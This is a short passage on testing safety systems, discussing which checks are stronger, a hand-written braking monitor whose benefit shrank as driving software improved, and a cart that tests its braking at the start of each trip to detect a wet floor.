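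Some of these checks are much stronger than others, because engineers can count the memory cells in a small circuit but not the hazards that a list of rules leaves out. Lee and Yannakakis note that testers of communication software can sometimes read the variables that represent its state. Checking the parts of a safety system also doesn't replace testing the whole. For example, the hand-written braking monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested prevented a smaller share of crashes after the driving software improved.

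A system can repeat some checks while it operates. The cart could brake for one step at the start of each trip, well away from any wall, and measure whether its speed falls by one. If it doesn't, the controller can switch to the wet-floor distances. This would detect a wet floor at the start of the trip, but not a puddle in front of the wall.
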